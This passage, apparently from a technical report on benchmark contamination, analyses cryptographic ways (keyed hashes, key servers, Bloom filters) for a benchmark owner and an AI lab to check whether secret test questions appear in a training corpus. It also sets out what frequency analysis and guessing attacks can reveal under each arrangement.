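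*r* = H(pk, *x*), *y* = E(pk, *x*; *r*).

To decrypt, the program recovers *x*, recomputes *r*, and rejects the ciphertext if re-encrypting *x* does not give *y*. The idea resembles SIV, except that anyone can compute this hash.

Their proof treats H as a *random oracle*, an imaginary function with completely random outputs that everyone must look up one at a time. The number of lookups *q* then limits how many texts an attacker can try. For a list of *v* texts with min-entropy µ, Theorem 1 states that

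Adv ≤ Adv_ind-cpa + 2·*q*·*v*/2^µ + 2·*q*·mpk.

Adv_ind-cpa is the advantage of an attacker with about the same running time against the original randomized scheme. mpk is the probability of the most likely public key, which matters because A_m might guess the key in advance. For ElGamal with 2^256 possible keys and *q* = 2^50, the last term is 2^−205. If the underlying scheme is sound, only the middle term is a concern.

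The middle term accounts for the attacker's guesses. A single guess equals any particular text on the list with probability at most 1/2^µ, so it hits one of the *v* texts with probability at most *v*/2^µ. After *q* guesses, the probability of at least one hit is at most *q*·*v*/2^µ, which is the middle term up to a factor of 2. Until the first hit, the hash values that the attacker looks up are unrelated to the secret ones.

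The running example has *v* = 24,000. Suppose the attacker can make *q* = 2^50 guesses, about a quadrillion.

| Min-entropy µ | Guessing term 2·*q*·*v*/2^µ | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 49 million | No guarantee |
| 60 bits | 47 | No guarantee |
| 66 bits | 0.73 | Almost no guarantee |
| 80 bits | 1 in 22,000 (about 2^−14) | Strong protection |
| 100 bits | 1 in 23 billion | Very strong protection |

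An advantage can never exceed 1, so a guessing term above 1 doesn't rule out any attack. It doesn't prove that an attack will work either, because the attacker also needs a good list of candidates. But if a window were one of 2^40 equally likely texts, and the attacker could list them, trying them all would take about a thousandth of the quadrillion guesses. Each extra bit of min-entropy halves the guessing term.

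The bound has to hold for every text on the list, so the window that is easiest to guess sets µ. If 23,999 windows have 100 bits of min-entropy and one has 30, then µ is 30 and the theorem guarantees nothing. This may look too strict, since losing one window out of 24,000 sounds harmless. But the neighbours of that window share 12 of its words, so an attacker who finds it can continue one word at a time. (How hard real exam questions are to guess is a separate matter, and a later section estimates the cost.)

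Stock phrases are therefore a privacy problem as well as a source of false alarms. The owner should cut any standard instruction out of the text before making windows. Deleting only the windows that consist entirely of the instruction is not enough, because the next window contains 12 words of the instruction and only one word of the question.

The theorem gives the lab much less protection because the lab's corpus includes public web pages. Anyone can copy a page, tag its windows and look for those tags in the lab's list. Windows from public pages have almost no min-entropy, so the lab needs another way to protect its list if it wants to hide which pages it collected.

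Bellare and colleagues extend the definition to functions that nobody can decrypt, and a plain hash meets it if we model the hash as a random oracle. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so the proofs are idealized. Boldyreva, Fehr and O'Neill (2008), in *On Notions of Security for Deterministic Encryption*, constructed schemes without random oracles, but these meet a slightly weaker definition. For a benchmark owner, the idealization is a minor concern compared with the value of µ, which nobody can measure exactly for English prose.

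### What a secret key changes

If computing tags requires a secret key, an outsider cannot compute them, and the protection no longer depends on how hard the text is to guess. Amanatidis and colleagues define security for this case by changing the ind-cpa game. The attacker again submits pairs of texts and receives encryptions of all the left texts or all the right ones. But two left texts must be equal exactly when the matching right texts are equal, and the two texts in each pair must have the same length. This forbids the trick with apple and grape, because its left texts are equal and its right texts are different.

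Suppose the left texts are heads, tails, heads and the right texts are tails, heads, tails. In both lists, the first and third texts are equal and the second is different. Under a secure scheme, the attacker cannot tell which list the machine encrypted, even though the attacker chose both lists and they contain only two different words. If the machine used a public function instead, the attacker could identify the list by applying the function to each word and comparing the results with the machine's output.

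So someone who has neither the key nor access to an encryption service learns only the lengths of the texts and their equality pattern. HMAC tags all have the same length, so they hide the text lengths too. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that their combination of a keyed hash and ordinary encryption meets the definition if both components are secure, and their bound contains no µ. If someone without the key compares the owner's list with the lab's, the equality pattern includes the matches between the two lists, which the check is supposed to reveal. It also includes repeats within each list, and frequency analysis of these repeats can sometimes identify common phrases.

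The guarantee fails if the attacker can get new texts encrypted after seeing the tags. Amanatidis and colleagues assume the attacker cannot do this, which they consider reasonable for a database whose owner does all the encrypting. In the heads-and-tails example, one request for the tag of "heads" would reveal the whole list. A secret key therefore prevents dictionary attacks by outsiders but not by key holders. Against a key holder, the owner has to rely on the text's min-entropy, with *q* as the number of tags the key holder can compute.

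### Shorter tags

The owner and the lab can also shorten the tags, for instance by keeping only the first 40 bits of each HMAC output. Different windows then share a tag more often, which produces false matches but leaves an attacker less certain that a matching guess is correct. Database engineers call this *bucketization* because each tag becomes a bucket that holds many texts.

A tag of λ bits has 2^λ possible values, so two different windows have the same tag by chance with probability 1/2^λ. Comparing 24,000 benchmark windows with ten trillion corpus windows makes 2.4 × 10^17 pairs, so the expected number of false matches is 2.4 × 10^17/2^λ. The table treats every corpus window as distinct.

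| Tag length | Expected accidental matches | Benchmark windows affected | Size of the corpus list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 bits | Practically none (7 × 10^−22) | None | 160 TB |
| 64 bits | 0.013 | Almost certainly none | 80 TB |
| 48 bits | 853 | About 840 | 60 TB |
| 40 bits | 218,000 | All but about 3 | 50 TB |

With 40-bit tags, each benchmark window has about nine accidental matches on average, so a clean corpus would look almost the same as a contaminated one. With 48-bit tags, accidental matches affect only 3.5% of windows and fall at random places in the benchmark, so a rule that requires 20 consecutive matching windows would almost never flag a question because of them. 64-bit tags need no such rule and still halve the storage.

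The privacy gain is harder to secure. Bellare and colleagues show that shortening the tag helps only if it is at least a few bits shorter than the text's min-entropy, so that many plausible texts share every tag. They divide the guessing term by the size of the smallest set of texts that share a tag. If a window were one of 2^60 equally likely texts and its tag had 40 bits, about a million texts would share the tag, and an attacker who tried every text still could not tell which of these was right. If the window had only 40 bits of min-entropy, a 40-bit tag would hide very little.

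An owner shouldn't rely on that gain, because overlapping windows largely cancel it. An attacker who guesses a whole question can compute all 48 of its tags. A wrong guess may match one 40-bit tag by luck, but it has practically no chance of matching all 48. The attacker can therefore rule out accidental matches the same way the owner does, by requiring consecutive matches. Short tags would protect the text better if the owner used one tag per question, but then changing a single word would hide a copy.

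Short tags also don't reliably hide how often a text occurs. Amanatidis and colleagues argue that a very common text still makes its bucket stand out. In the running example, if a window appears a million times in the corpus, its 40-bit tag would occur about 1,000,009 times, while most other tags would occur around nine times.

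## Running the test under different key holders

Whoever holds the key can test guesses at the questions, so the choice of key holder matters more than the choice of hash. The owner and the lab can arrange the check in at least five ways, and each leaves someone able to cheat.

### What an honest run costs

The corpus in the running example yields about 10^13 windows, and each one needs a tag. If a processor core computes ten million tags a second, tagging them all takes a million core-seconds, or about 12 core-days. A server with 100 cores would finish in under three hours.

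Ten million tags a second is a cautious figure. Aumasson and Bernstein's *SipHash* describes a keyed hash built for short inputs that processes 16 bytes in 140 processor cycles. For 64-byte inputs, about the length of the first lighthouse window, *Faster 64-bit universal hashing using carry-less multiplications* (2015) reports 3.1 cycles per byte on an Intel processor. That is about 200 cycles per tag, or 15 million tags a second at 3 GHz. *Fast keyed hash/pseudo-random function using SIMD multiply and permute* (2016) describes a keyed hash 5.2 times as fast as SipHash on 1-kilobyte inputs, though a 65-character window is probably too short to get the full benefit. HMAC with SHA-256 is slower, but even at a tenth of the assumed rate the corpus would take about 120 core-days.

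The program also has to read and clean the text, which may take longer than the tagging. At five or six bytes per word, the corpus is 50 to 60 terabytes. The FLUX team used *decon*, a plain-text search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which checks 30 gigabytes of web text in 176 seconds in an example from its documentation. At that speed, 60 terabytes would take the same machine about four days. Decon samples the text instead of checking every run of words, so a full check would take somewhat longer.

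Moving the tags is harder than computing them. The benchmark's 24,000 tags, at 16 bytes each, fill 384 kilobytes, which fits in an email. The corpus tags fill 160 terabytes, about three times as much as the text they came from, and would take a day and a half to send over a 10-gigabit connection. It's much easier to send the benchmark's tags to the lab, which can then compute each corpus tag, look it up among the benchmark's tags and discard it.

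### The open baseline: handing over the questions

The check needs no encryption if the owner is willing to show the questions to whoever runs the search.

1. The owner sends the 500 questions as plain text.
2. The searcher looks for their windows in the corpus.
3. The searcher reads the matching documents and reports which questions leaked.

Labs already do this with public benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes scanning all the training data against 208 benchmarks. The scan used a modified version of decon, which indexes hashed 8-token runs from the test questions. When a training document contains one of these runs, the program extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. The team removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results.

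Reading the matches helps catch mistakes that tags would hide. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the first version of decon failed to remove questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, which asks short questions about a passage. The developers tuned the scoring by repeatedly reviewing what decon flagged.

An owner can also have someone search public web crawls without involving a lab. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 45.6 terabytes of text, including several recent crawls, in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. It used an FM-index, a data structure that compresses text and makes it searchable, and the index takes up 44% as much space as the original text. The test looks for 50-character strings, one starting at each word of a question. A question counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur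 somewhere in the corpus, and as "suspicious" if at least 20% but less than 80% do.

They then retrieved the documents behind the dirty questions and had a language model sort them. In the DCLM web corpus, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9% appeared without an answer, and 1% were false alarms. An encrypted check gives only the matches, so someone would still have to open the text to make these distinctions.

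Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lets anyone run the search by uploading a file of questions or naming a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, and it posts the results in a public bulletin. The figures vary a lot between crawls. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the dirty share was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, then 74.2% and 7.3% in the next two listed. Presumably the second crawl picked up a copy of most of the test and the other two did not. A clean result for one crawl is therefore weak evidence about a lab that trained on another.

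Uploading a secret benchmark to a website would expose its questions, so the owner can run the same search on their own machine instead. Xu and colleagues needed 11.8 days to index a 9-terabyte crawl, and the index took up 4 terabytes. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string in it took 8 seconds, so looking up 24,000 much shorter windows should take a few hours. The search shows whether the questions have reached the open web, but not whether they reached a lab by another route, such as through its own servers during testing.

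### 1. The owner publishes its tags

The simplest encrypted arrangement has no secret key.

1. The owner computes a plain hash of each of its 24,000 windows, or encrypts each one deterministically under a public key.
2. The owner publishes the list or sends it to the lab.
3. The lab tags its own windows in the same way and looks each one up in the owner's list.
4. The lab reads the matching passages in its corpus and tells the owner which tags matched.

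The public-key version requires more storage and computation but has little advantage. RSA-DOAEP, one of the schemes that Bellare and colleagues proposed in 2007, produces ciphertexts no longer than the text, but the text must be at least as long as the RSA modulus, a large number in the public key. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the owner would have to pad each 65-character window to 256 bytes, and the list would grow to about 6 megabytes. The lab would also have to perform ten trillion public-key operations, each far slower than a hash. The owner could instead add a *salt*, a random public string, to every window before hashing it. An attacker would then have to build a new dictionary for each benchmark, just as with a public key, but the salt would require almost no extra storage or computation.

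A dishonest lab can find matches and report none, because nobody else sees the corpus. Anyone who obtains the list can test ten million guesses a second per core against it, and the owner can't take the list back. People can keep attacking it with better guesses and faster computers for as long as the questions are in use.

Password systems address this problem with a deliberately slow hash. Bricman's hashmarks also uses one, with each question as the salt for its answer. Neither slow hashing nor salting works well for searching a corpus. Slow hashing works when the honest user has to compute only a few hashes, but here the honest lab would compute more than most attackers. If a hash took a tenth of a second, an attacker with a million good guesses would need about 28 core-hours, while the lab would need about 32,000 core-years. A separate salt for each window would force the lab to hash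 its entire corpus 24,000 times.

### 2. The lab gets a secret key

The owner can keep outsiders from guessing by switching to a keyed hash and sharing the key with the lab alone.

1. The owner generates a random 128-bit key and computes the 24,000 tags, which takes a few milliseconds.
2. The owner sends the tags and the key to the lab over a private channel.
3. The lab tags its corpus under the key and looks for matches.
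4. The lab reports the matches and deletes the key.

The test takes as much computing as it does with public tags. The lab can still test guesses at full speed, and so can anyone who steals both the tags and the key. The owner can ask the lab to give the key only to a small team that has no part in training, but can't confirm that the team deleted every copy. If the owner gives each lab a different key, a key leaked from one lab at least won't unlock a list stolen from another.

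The lab can also cheat by searching only part of its corpus or by removing incriminating files once it has the key. It should therefore commit cryptographically to a particular corpus before the owner releases the key.

Sharing the key is still better than sending the questions, because a model accidentally trained on the tags would learn nothing about the questions. A shared key may be enough for an owner who fears accidents more than a deliberate attack by the lab, and it requires no new infrastructure.

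### 3. The owner keeps the key

An owner who doesn't trust the lab with the key can offer to do the tagging.

1. The owner generates a key and tags its own windows.
2. The lab sends its text to the owner.
3. The owner tags every window of that text and compares the two lists.
4. The owner tells the lab which passages matched.

In this form the encryption achieves nothing, because the owner has both texts and could search them directly. The lab also has to send 50 to 60 terabytes of trade secrets to an outsider, who could keep a copy or search it for something else. The lab might agree to this for a small collection, such as practice exams bought from a supplier, but it probably wouldn't for the whole corpus.

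The owner could return the tags, along with its own list of tags for the benchmark questions, and let the lab compare them. The lab could then test guesses about the secret questions by mixing invented questions into the text it sends. The owner can read that text and might notice a few million invented exam questions, but it would be less likely to notice a few thousand among ten trillion words.

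Oblivious tag computation makes the arrangement useful by letting the owner compute tags without seeing the text. However, each tag takes much more work to compute, and the owner can no longer spot guesses.

### 4. A third party holds the key

In DupLESS, a file-storage system that Bellare and colleagues published in 2013, a company's employees store encrypted files with an outside provider. Their computers get each file's key from a key server inside the company. An outsider who steals a ciphertext can't test guesses about the file's contents, because they can't log in to the key server. An attacker who has taken over an employee's computer can log in, but must send the server a request for each guess, and the server limits the number of requests.

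The limit is based on normal use, so if no employee stores more than two million files a week, the server answers at most two million requests a week from any one user, or about three guesses a second. Without the server, an attacker could make up to 12,000 guesses a second on one processor. If someone breaks into the server itself, the protection falls back to that of convergent encryption, where anyone can guess. The system adds little delay. In one test, uploading a 1-megabyte file took about 17% longer than with no encryption.

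A benchmark check on this model could run as follows.

1. An independent organization, such as an auditor, generates the key and keeps it on a server.
2. The owner logs in and obtains tags for its 24,000 windows.
3. The lab logs in and obtains tags for its corpus, up to an agreed quota.
4. The server logs when each party made requests and how many.
5. A second server, which has no access to the key, receives both lists and reports the number of matches for each question.

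The quota is harder to set than in DupLESS because the lab legitimately needs so many requests. At two million requests a week, tagging the corpus would take about 96,000 years. To finish in a week, the server would have to answer 16.5 million requests a second. A lab with that allowance could slip in a billion guesses without the log showing anything unusual, because they would make up only 0.01% of its requests.

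A limit still caps the number of guesses. Ten trillion is about 2^43, roughly a hundredth of the quadrillion assumed earlier. For windows with 66 bits of min-entropy, that lowers the guessing term in Bellare and colleagues' bound from 0.73 to 0.0065. The auditor can also erase the key after the run, so nobody can test new guesses later. And if the second server reports nothing until the lab has submitted its full list, the lab can't find one correct window and then extend it word by word, because each extension would need another request.

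DNA manufacturers already use a similar system. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA against a secret list of dangerous sequences. Customers want to keep their orders private, as the lab does its corpus. SecureDNA cuts each order into windows of 30 or 42 DNA letters, or 20 amino acids, and looks for exact matches.

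Baum and colleagues reject both plain hashes and a shared key because either would let both sides test guesses. Their key server limits requests to what the world's manufacturers could plausibly need. A separate database server stores the hashes of the dangerous sequences but doesn't hold the key. After each check, the database server issues a signed, dated statement of how many windows it compared and which version of the list it used. An auditor could give the owner and the lab a similar receipt.

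A single key server is still a weak point, since anyone who takes it over can test guesses at both secrets. SecureDNA therefore splits the key. In the configuration that Baum and colleagues illustrate, five servers hold one share each, and any three can jointly compute a tag without reassembling the key in one place. Two servers can fail without stopping the service, and an attacker who controls only two learns nothing about the key. The servers also renew their shares regularly, for instance every two weeks, so an attacker has to break into three of them between renewals. For a benchmark, the owner, the lab and the auditor could hold one share each, with all three needed to compute a tag.

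Request limits work only if the server knows who is asking. SecureDNA's servers record how many sequences each client submits and check the total for the past 24 hours. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness in how the servers identified clients, which was fixed in version 1.1.0. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it relies mainly on monitoring for unusual behaviour. A benchmark check would have only two clients to identify, but the lab's normal traffic would be large enough to hide a lot of misuse.

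The other obstacle is the cost of hardware. SecureDNA's key servers compute tags without seeing the DNA sequences, and this method is slow. A server with a four-core processor handles about 4,400 DNA letters a second. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen several trillion letters a year. If one corpus window took as much work as one DNA letter, the same hardware would need a few years to process the lab's corpus, and finishing in a month would take dozens of times as much hardware. The auditor could finish within days by using an ordinary keyed hash, but then the lab would have to let the auditor read its corpus.

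### 5. The lab publishes a filter of its corpus

The owner can keep its questions on its own computers if the lab sends out a compressed record of the corpus. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built such records for two open collections using *Bloom filters*. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a text, the program computes several hashes of it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a text, it computes the positions the same way and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the text was never added. If all of them are 1, the text is probably in the collection, but the match may be false because other texts can set the same bits.

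The filter for the Pile, an open corpus of about 1.25 terabytes, took 12 hours to build on a 40-core machine and fills 27 gigabytes. It uses about 14 bits per piece of text and gives a false match for about one piece in 1,000. A filter with a tenth as many false matches would fill 36 gigabytes.

To save space, Marone and Van Durme cut each document into 50-character tiles that don't overlap and added only those, instead of every window. Someone looking up a text checks every 50-character window of it, because the tiles could have started anywhere. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a complete tile. With 13-word tiles, a passage needs at least 25 words to guarantee this.

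For the running example, the protocol would be:

1. The lab cuts its corpus into about 770 billion tiles of 13 words and adds them to a filter.
2. The lab gives the owner a copy, or publishes it.
3. The owner looks up its 24,000 windows on its own machine.
4. The owner sees which windows match, and the lab sees nothing.

At 14 bits per tile, the filter would take up about 1.3 terabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the full list of tags. The owner should expect about 24 false matches. A word-for-word copy of a question contains three or four complete tiles, so it produces matches exactly 13 words apart. If false matches are independent, three in a row with that spacing would occur in about one check in 90,000. When Marone and Van Durme looked up newspaper articles written after the Pile, they found only isolated matches. One of these was genuine, because the name of an American counterintelligence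 centre filled 50 characters. The "ship" version of the lighthouse question would still produce two or three matches.

The tiles would also save work in the other arrangements. A lab that tagged only every thirteenth window would need 770 billion requests to a key server instead of ten trillion. But each question would then have only three or four possible matches, so the owner would have more trouble recognizing lightly edited copies.

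Marone and Van Durme suggest that companies with closed models could release such a filter, because it contains only hashes of some passages. Tiles protect private documents somewhat better than overlapping windows do, since someone who knows one passage has to guess the next 13 words all at once instead of one at a time. But a company that releases a filter still takes a risk, because anyone who has it can check it for any number of public pages.

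The method has worked where the developer did not need to keep its training data secret. Marone and Van Durme's second filter covers the training data of StarCoder, an open model that writes code. A code editor plug-in uses the filter to highlight generated code that overlaps with that data. The service runs on one rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

A lab could protect itself by building the filter with a secret key. The owner would then need the lab's help to tag 24,000 windows, and oblivious tag computation would keep the lab from reading them. Since an honest owner needs only 24,000 tags rather than ten trillion, the lab could refuse any requests beyond that number, which would leave little room for exploring the rest of its corpus.

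### Who can guess, and what each side learns

In all five arrangements, the lab chooses which text to submit or search. The table assumes a fast hash and the running example's numbers.

| Arrangement | Who can test guesses | At what rate | What the lab learns | What the owner learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open baseline | The searcher has no need to guess | Not applicable | All the questions, if it runs the search | What the searcher reports |
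| 1. Published tags | Anyone with the list | Ten million a second per core | Which of its passages match | What the lab reports |
| 2. Shared key | The lab, or anyone with both the key and the tags | Ten million a second per core | Which of its passages match | What the lab reports |
| 3. Owner keeps the key | The lab, if it has the owner's tags and gets its own back | As fast as the owner answers | What the owner reports, or the matches if it compares the tags | All the text that the lab sends |
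| 4. Key server | The lab, within its quota; the key server's operator, if it obtains the tags | 16.5 million a second for the lab in a one-week run; no limit for the operator | Number of matches per question | Number of matches per question |
| 5. Published filter | Nobody against the questions; anyone with the filter against the corpus | Millions a second per core | Nothing | Which windows match, and whether any other text it tries is in the corpus |

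## What the tags and matches reveal without guessing

An observer who has no key and tests no guesses can still learn something from a list of tags, because equal windows have equal tags. The example here is a toy benchmark of five questions, cut into three-word windows instead of 13-word ones, with a letter for each tag.

| Question | Words | Tags, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the capital of Peru. | 5 | A B C |
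| Name the capital of Chad. | 5 | A B D |
| Ana sold nine eggs to Ben. Who bought eggs? | 9 | E F G H I J K |
| Ana sold nine eggs to Ben. How many did Ana sell? | 11 | E F G H L M N O P |
| Why does ice float on water? | 6 | Q R S T |

The observer sees only the last column. If the owner sends the tags grouped by question and in their original order, the observer can count five questions. Each has two more words than tags, so their lengths are 5, 5, 9, 11 and 6 words. (With 13-word windows, a question has 12 more words than tags.) Lengths alone can identify questions that the owner took from somewhere else. If question lengths were spread evenly between 40 and 80 words, two unrelated sets of five questions would have the same lengths in the same order about once in 116 million cases. A lab that suspected the owner of reusing an old exam could check by comparing the exam's question lengths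 with those worked out from the tags.

Repeated tags also show which questions share wording. The first two groups both begin with A B, so those questions share their first four words and differ in the fifth, which suggests a template or a standard instruction. The third and fourth groups share E F G H, so they start with the same six words, as two questions about one passage might. The observer still doesn't know the words. But if the owner publishes "Name the capital of Peru" as a sample question, its five words mean it must be one of the first two groups, so the other also begins "Name the capital of".

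If the owner publishes two releases under the same key, an observer can see what changed. Suppose the owner drops the question about ice and adds "Name the capital of Mali". Q R S T disappear and a new group, A B U, appears. The observer learns that the owner withdrew a six-word question and wrote another from the old template. *Zebrafix* (2025) describes a similar leak in AMD's SEV-SNP, a hardware feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Writing the same 16 bytes to the same address again produces the same ciphertext, so someone who controls the host computer can see whether a secret value has changed.

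### Frequency analysis

If tags repeat often enough, an observer may be able to work out the text behind them. The usual method is frequency analysis, which the philosopher al-Kindi described in the ninth century:

1. Count how often each tag occurs in the hidden list.
2. Find readable text of the same kind and count how often each window occurs in it.
3. Sort both lists from most to least frequent.
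4. Match them by rank, so that the most common tag stands for the most common window, the second for the second, and so on.

The method works without a key, but only when the counts differ clearly. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of three keywords, "invoice", "contract" and "budget", that each appear in 20% of a company's documents. Their counts don't show which hidden keyword is which.

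Frequency analysis works very well on data with few possible values. Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tried it on simulated encrypted databases containing the 2009 patient records of 200 large American hospitals. They used 2004 records, mostly from other hospitals, as reference data. In all 200 hospitals they recovered whether each patient had died, and in 99% of them they recovered every patient's mortality risk, which has four levels. To identify the deaths, an attacker only has to know that more patients survive than die. Age was much harder, because it has 125 possible values and many of them are about equally common. The attack recovered it for at least 10% of patients in 84.5% of the hospitals.

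Naveed and colleagues also tried a version that compares the counts themselves instead of their ranks. It finds the reordering X of the reference counts π that minimizes the distance ‖ψ − Xπ‖ to the tag counts ψ. With Euclidean distance, it decrypted exactly the same values as ranking did. Unlike ranking, it also measures how well a reference column fits, which helps when the column names are hidden too. In all 200 hospitals, it distinguished the sex column from the column recording deaths. For race, insurance and type of admission, which have about six values each, it picked the right column in 116 to 152 hospitals.

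For text, counts alone are much less useful, but the attacker can also look at which words occur together. In *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007) studied search logs in which a hash replaces each word. They took two samples of about three million Yahoo queries each, from a week apart, hashed one and used the other as the reference. They called matching by frequency alone "hopeless". Their better method starts with a rough matching of hashes to words, then repeatedly improves it by comparing which hashes occur together with which words occur together. Queries for Tom Cruise, for example, help to identify the hash of "Tom", which then helps to decode queries for less famous people called Tom.

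The method correctly identified 99% of the 1,000 most common hashes, counting only those whose words were also among the most common in the reference log. Accuracy fell to 83% for the top 8,000 and 68% for the top 16,000, where the rarest words still occurred more than 50 times. Some errors were near misses, such as "april" for "may".

Encrypted backups are a closer comparison, because they consist of long sequences that mostly occur once. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on storage systems that encrypt files deterministically, in pieces of a few kilobytes. The attacker has a readable copy of an older backup and sees the encrypted pieces of the newest one in order. Matching the pieces by frequency rank almost always fails, because many pieces have the same count and every edit to a file shifts the ranks.

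The *locality-based* attack uses ranking only to identify the most common piece. It then matches the pieces that most often come just before and after that piece in each backup, and repeats this from every new match. The table shows the share of distinct pieces each attack identified using the most recent older backup.

| Data | Ranking by frequency | Following neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home directories of six users | At most 0.0001% | 23.2% |
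| Repeatedly altered Ubuntu disk image | At most 0.02% | 9.4% |
| Students' virtual machines | At most 0.005% | 14.5% |

Also using the sizes of the pieces raised the result for the home directories to 33.6%. HMAC tags all have the same length, so they don't provide that clue.

### How far the attacks carry over to a benchmark

Most windows in a benchmark occur once, so their tags can't be ranked by frequency. In the toy benchmark, six tags occur twice and 14 occur once, and about 63 trillion assignments of windows to tags fit those counts equally well. A larger benchmark doesn't help the attacker much, because long windows rarely repeat even in very large collections. Marone and Van Durme found that only about 1.6% of 50-character windows in a large part of the Pile also occurred elsewhere in it, compared with 7.5% of 25-character windows and 79% of 10-character ones. A 13-word window is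 usually longer than 50 characters, and a careful owner will have removed the stock instructions that repeat most.

Following neighbours doesn't help with unique windows either. A question with 48 tags that occur nowhere else looks like every other question of that length. The attack on backups succeeded because the attacker already had most of the text in an older version, and it could identify only pieces that appeared in both. An attacker with a leaked copy of last year's benchmark could similarly find out which of those questions are still in use, and then train a model on exactly those. An owner who has never lost a copy has little to fear from frequency analysis. (Unmatched questions are still open to guessing by a key holder, as the next section explains.)

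The lab's corpus is a much better target, because web text is full of repeats. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten large corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and found that about half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates. In C4, another web corpus, a run of ten question marks occurs nine million times. Deleting punctuation would remove that run but not standard blog text such as "You can follow any responses to this entry through", which is also among the most common ten-token sequences in C4.

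Much of the reference text is also free to download. An observer who received the corpus tags in their original order could start from a common piece of blog text and then identify the pieces around it, using a public web crawl in place of the older backup. Li and colleagues tested something similar with the Ubuntu disk image, using only its public first version as a reference. They still identified 6% of the pieces after ten rounds of changes. The counts are also sensitive, because developers repeat some sources on purpose. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates for this reason, and an observer who recognized a source could see how heavily a lab had weighted it.

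### What an honest run shows the lab

When the lab looks up the owner's tags in its own corpus, it learns the exact text of each matching window and can open the surrounding document. If the corpus contains a word-for-word copy of the lighthouse question, 48 matches in a row show the lab where the question begins and ends. The check therefore exposes leaked questions to the lab even if everyone follows the rules.

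Results for public benchmarks suggest that the number of exposed questions could be very small or very large. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared 44,000 benchmark questions with a training corpus. Most had no significant overlap, though some from ARC-Easy, MMLU and BoolQ overlapped very heavily. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and reported that 67 did not appear. Of the other 15, eight had more than half of their examples in RedPajama. A secret benchmark should be less exposed than these public ones unless someone has posted the whole file.

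A match can harm the owner, even though the text was already in the corpus and the owner should retire a leaked question anyway, because it shows the lab which text is a test question. Before the check, nobody at the lab knew this about those 60 words among ten trillion. Afterwards, a dishonest lab could train on that page more often, or write a thousand practice questions like it. An honest lab could delete the page before the next training run, which is one of the reasons for running the check.

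The document around a matched question can reveal more than the question itself. If several matches lead to the same textbook or collection of case reports, the lab has probably found a source for the questions that did not match. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes pages that contain only a test input from pages that also contain its answer. A match on the second kind of page gives the lab both the question and the answer. Sometimes only a reading passage matches. *Latxa* (2024), the report on a Basque language model, did not count such matches as contamination because the questions and answers did not appear with the passages. But when the benchmark is secret, such a match still shows the lab which passage the questions are about.

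A near-copy also exposes part of the original. Suppose the corpus contains the lighthouse question with "ship" instead of "boat". The lab sees 10 matches, a gap of 13 windows, then 25 more matches. It now knows every word of the secret question except the 23rd, and it knows that this word isn't "ship".

The key-server arrangement avoids most of this because the lab gets only the number of matches for each question, but the lab then doesn't learn which pages to delete. Counts can also leak text if someone can repeat the check with lists of their choice, as a later section explains. Labs may also prefer to keep the details private. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that almost all developers were willing to share overlap scores for individual test questions, but without identifying the questions or the matching text. A benchmark owner who received only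 those scores could estimate how much had leaked, but wouldn't know which questions to retire.

### What the corpus tags show the owner

If the lab instead sends its corpus tags to an owner who has the key, the lab is the one that leaks information, because the owner can check whether any public page is in the corpus. Marone and Van Durme consider such checks a benefit, because writers and programmers could find out whether a developer had used their work. A lab might object because the checks can also suggest that it used restricted material. When Marone and Van Durme searched the Pile for AMR2.0, a research dataset whose distributor's licences typically forbid redistribution, they found about 8% of the text they would have expected if the dataset had been included. For a set of summaries taken from BBC articles, the figure was 40%. A benchmark owner with the lab's tags could calculate the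 same figures for any publisher.

Some developers accept this. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on the code-writing model, describes a public search index of the training data as well as the filter of hashed strings, so anyone can read the files behind a match. Those files came from a collection of openly licensed code, so publishing them is much less risky than it would be for a lab with a proprietary data mix.

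### Hiding the pattern

The owner can remove most of the equality pattern with almost no extra work by deleting duplicate tags and shuffling the rest into one list. In the toy benchmark, this leaves 20 letters in random order, and an observer learns only that there are 20 different windows. When the lab returns the matching tags, the owner can still count the matches for each question using its private list of windows and tags. Shuffling doesn't hide a leaked question from the lab, because the question's windows are still next to each other in the lab's own copy.

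Li and colleagues tested shuffling together with a second defence, in which neighbouring pieces share a key that depends on their contents, so some identical pieces get different ciphertexts. They gave the attacker 0.2% of the answers to start with. With the second defence alone, the attacker ended up with 3.4% to 7.3% of the pieces. With both defences, the attacker ended up with at most 0.24%, including the initial 0.2%. The system lost only 3.6 percentage points of its storage savings at most. Only the shuffling is useful for a benchmark check, because a question copied onto a web page has different neighbours there, and keys that depend on the surrounding text would hide the match.

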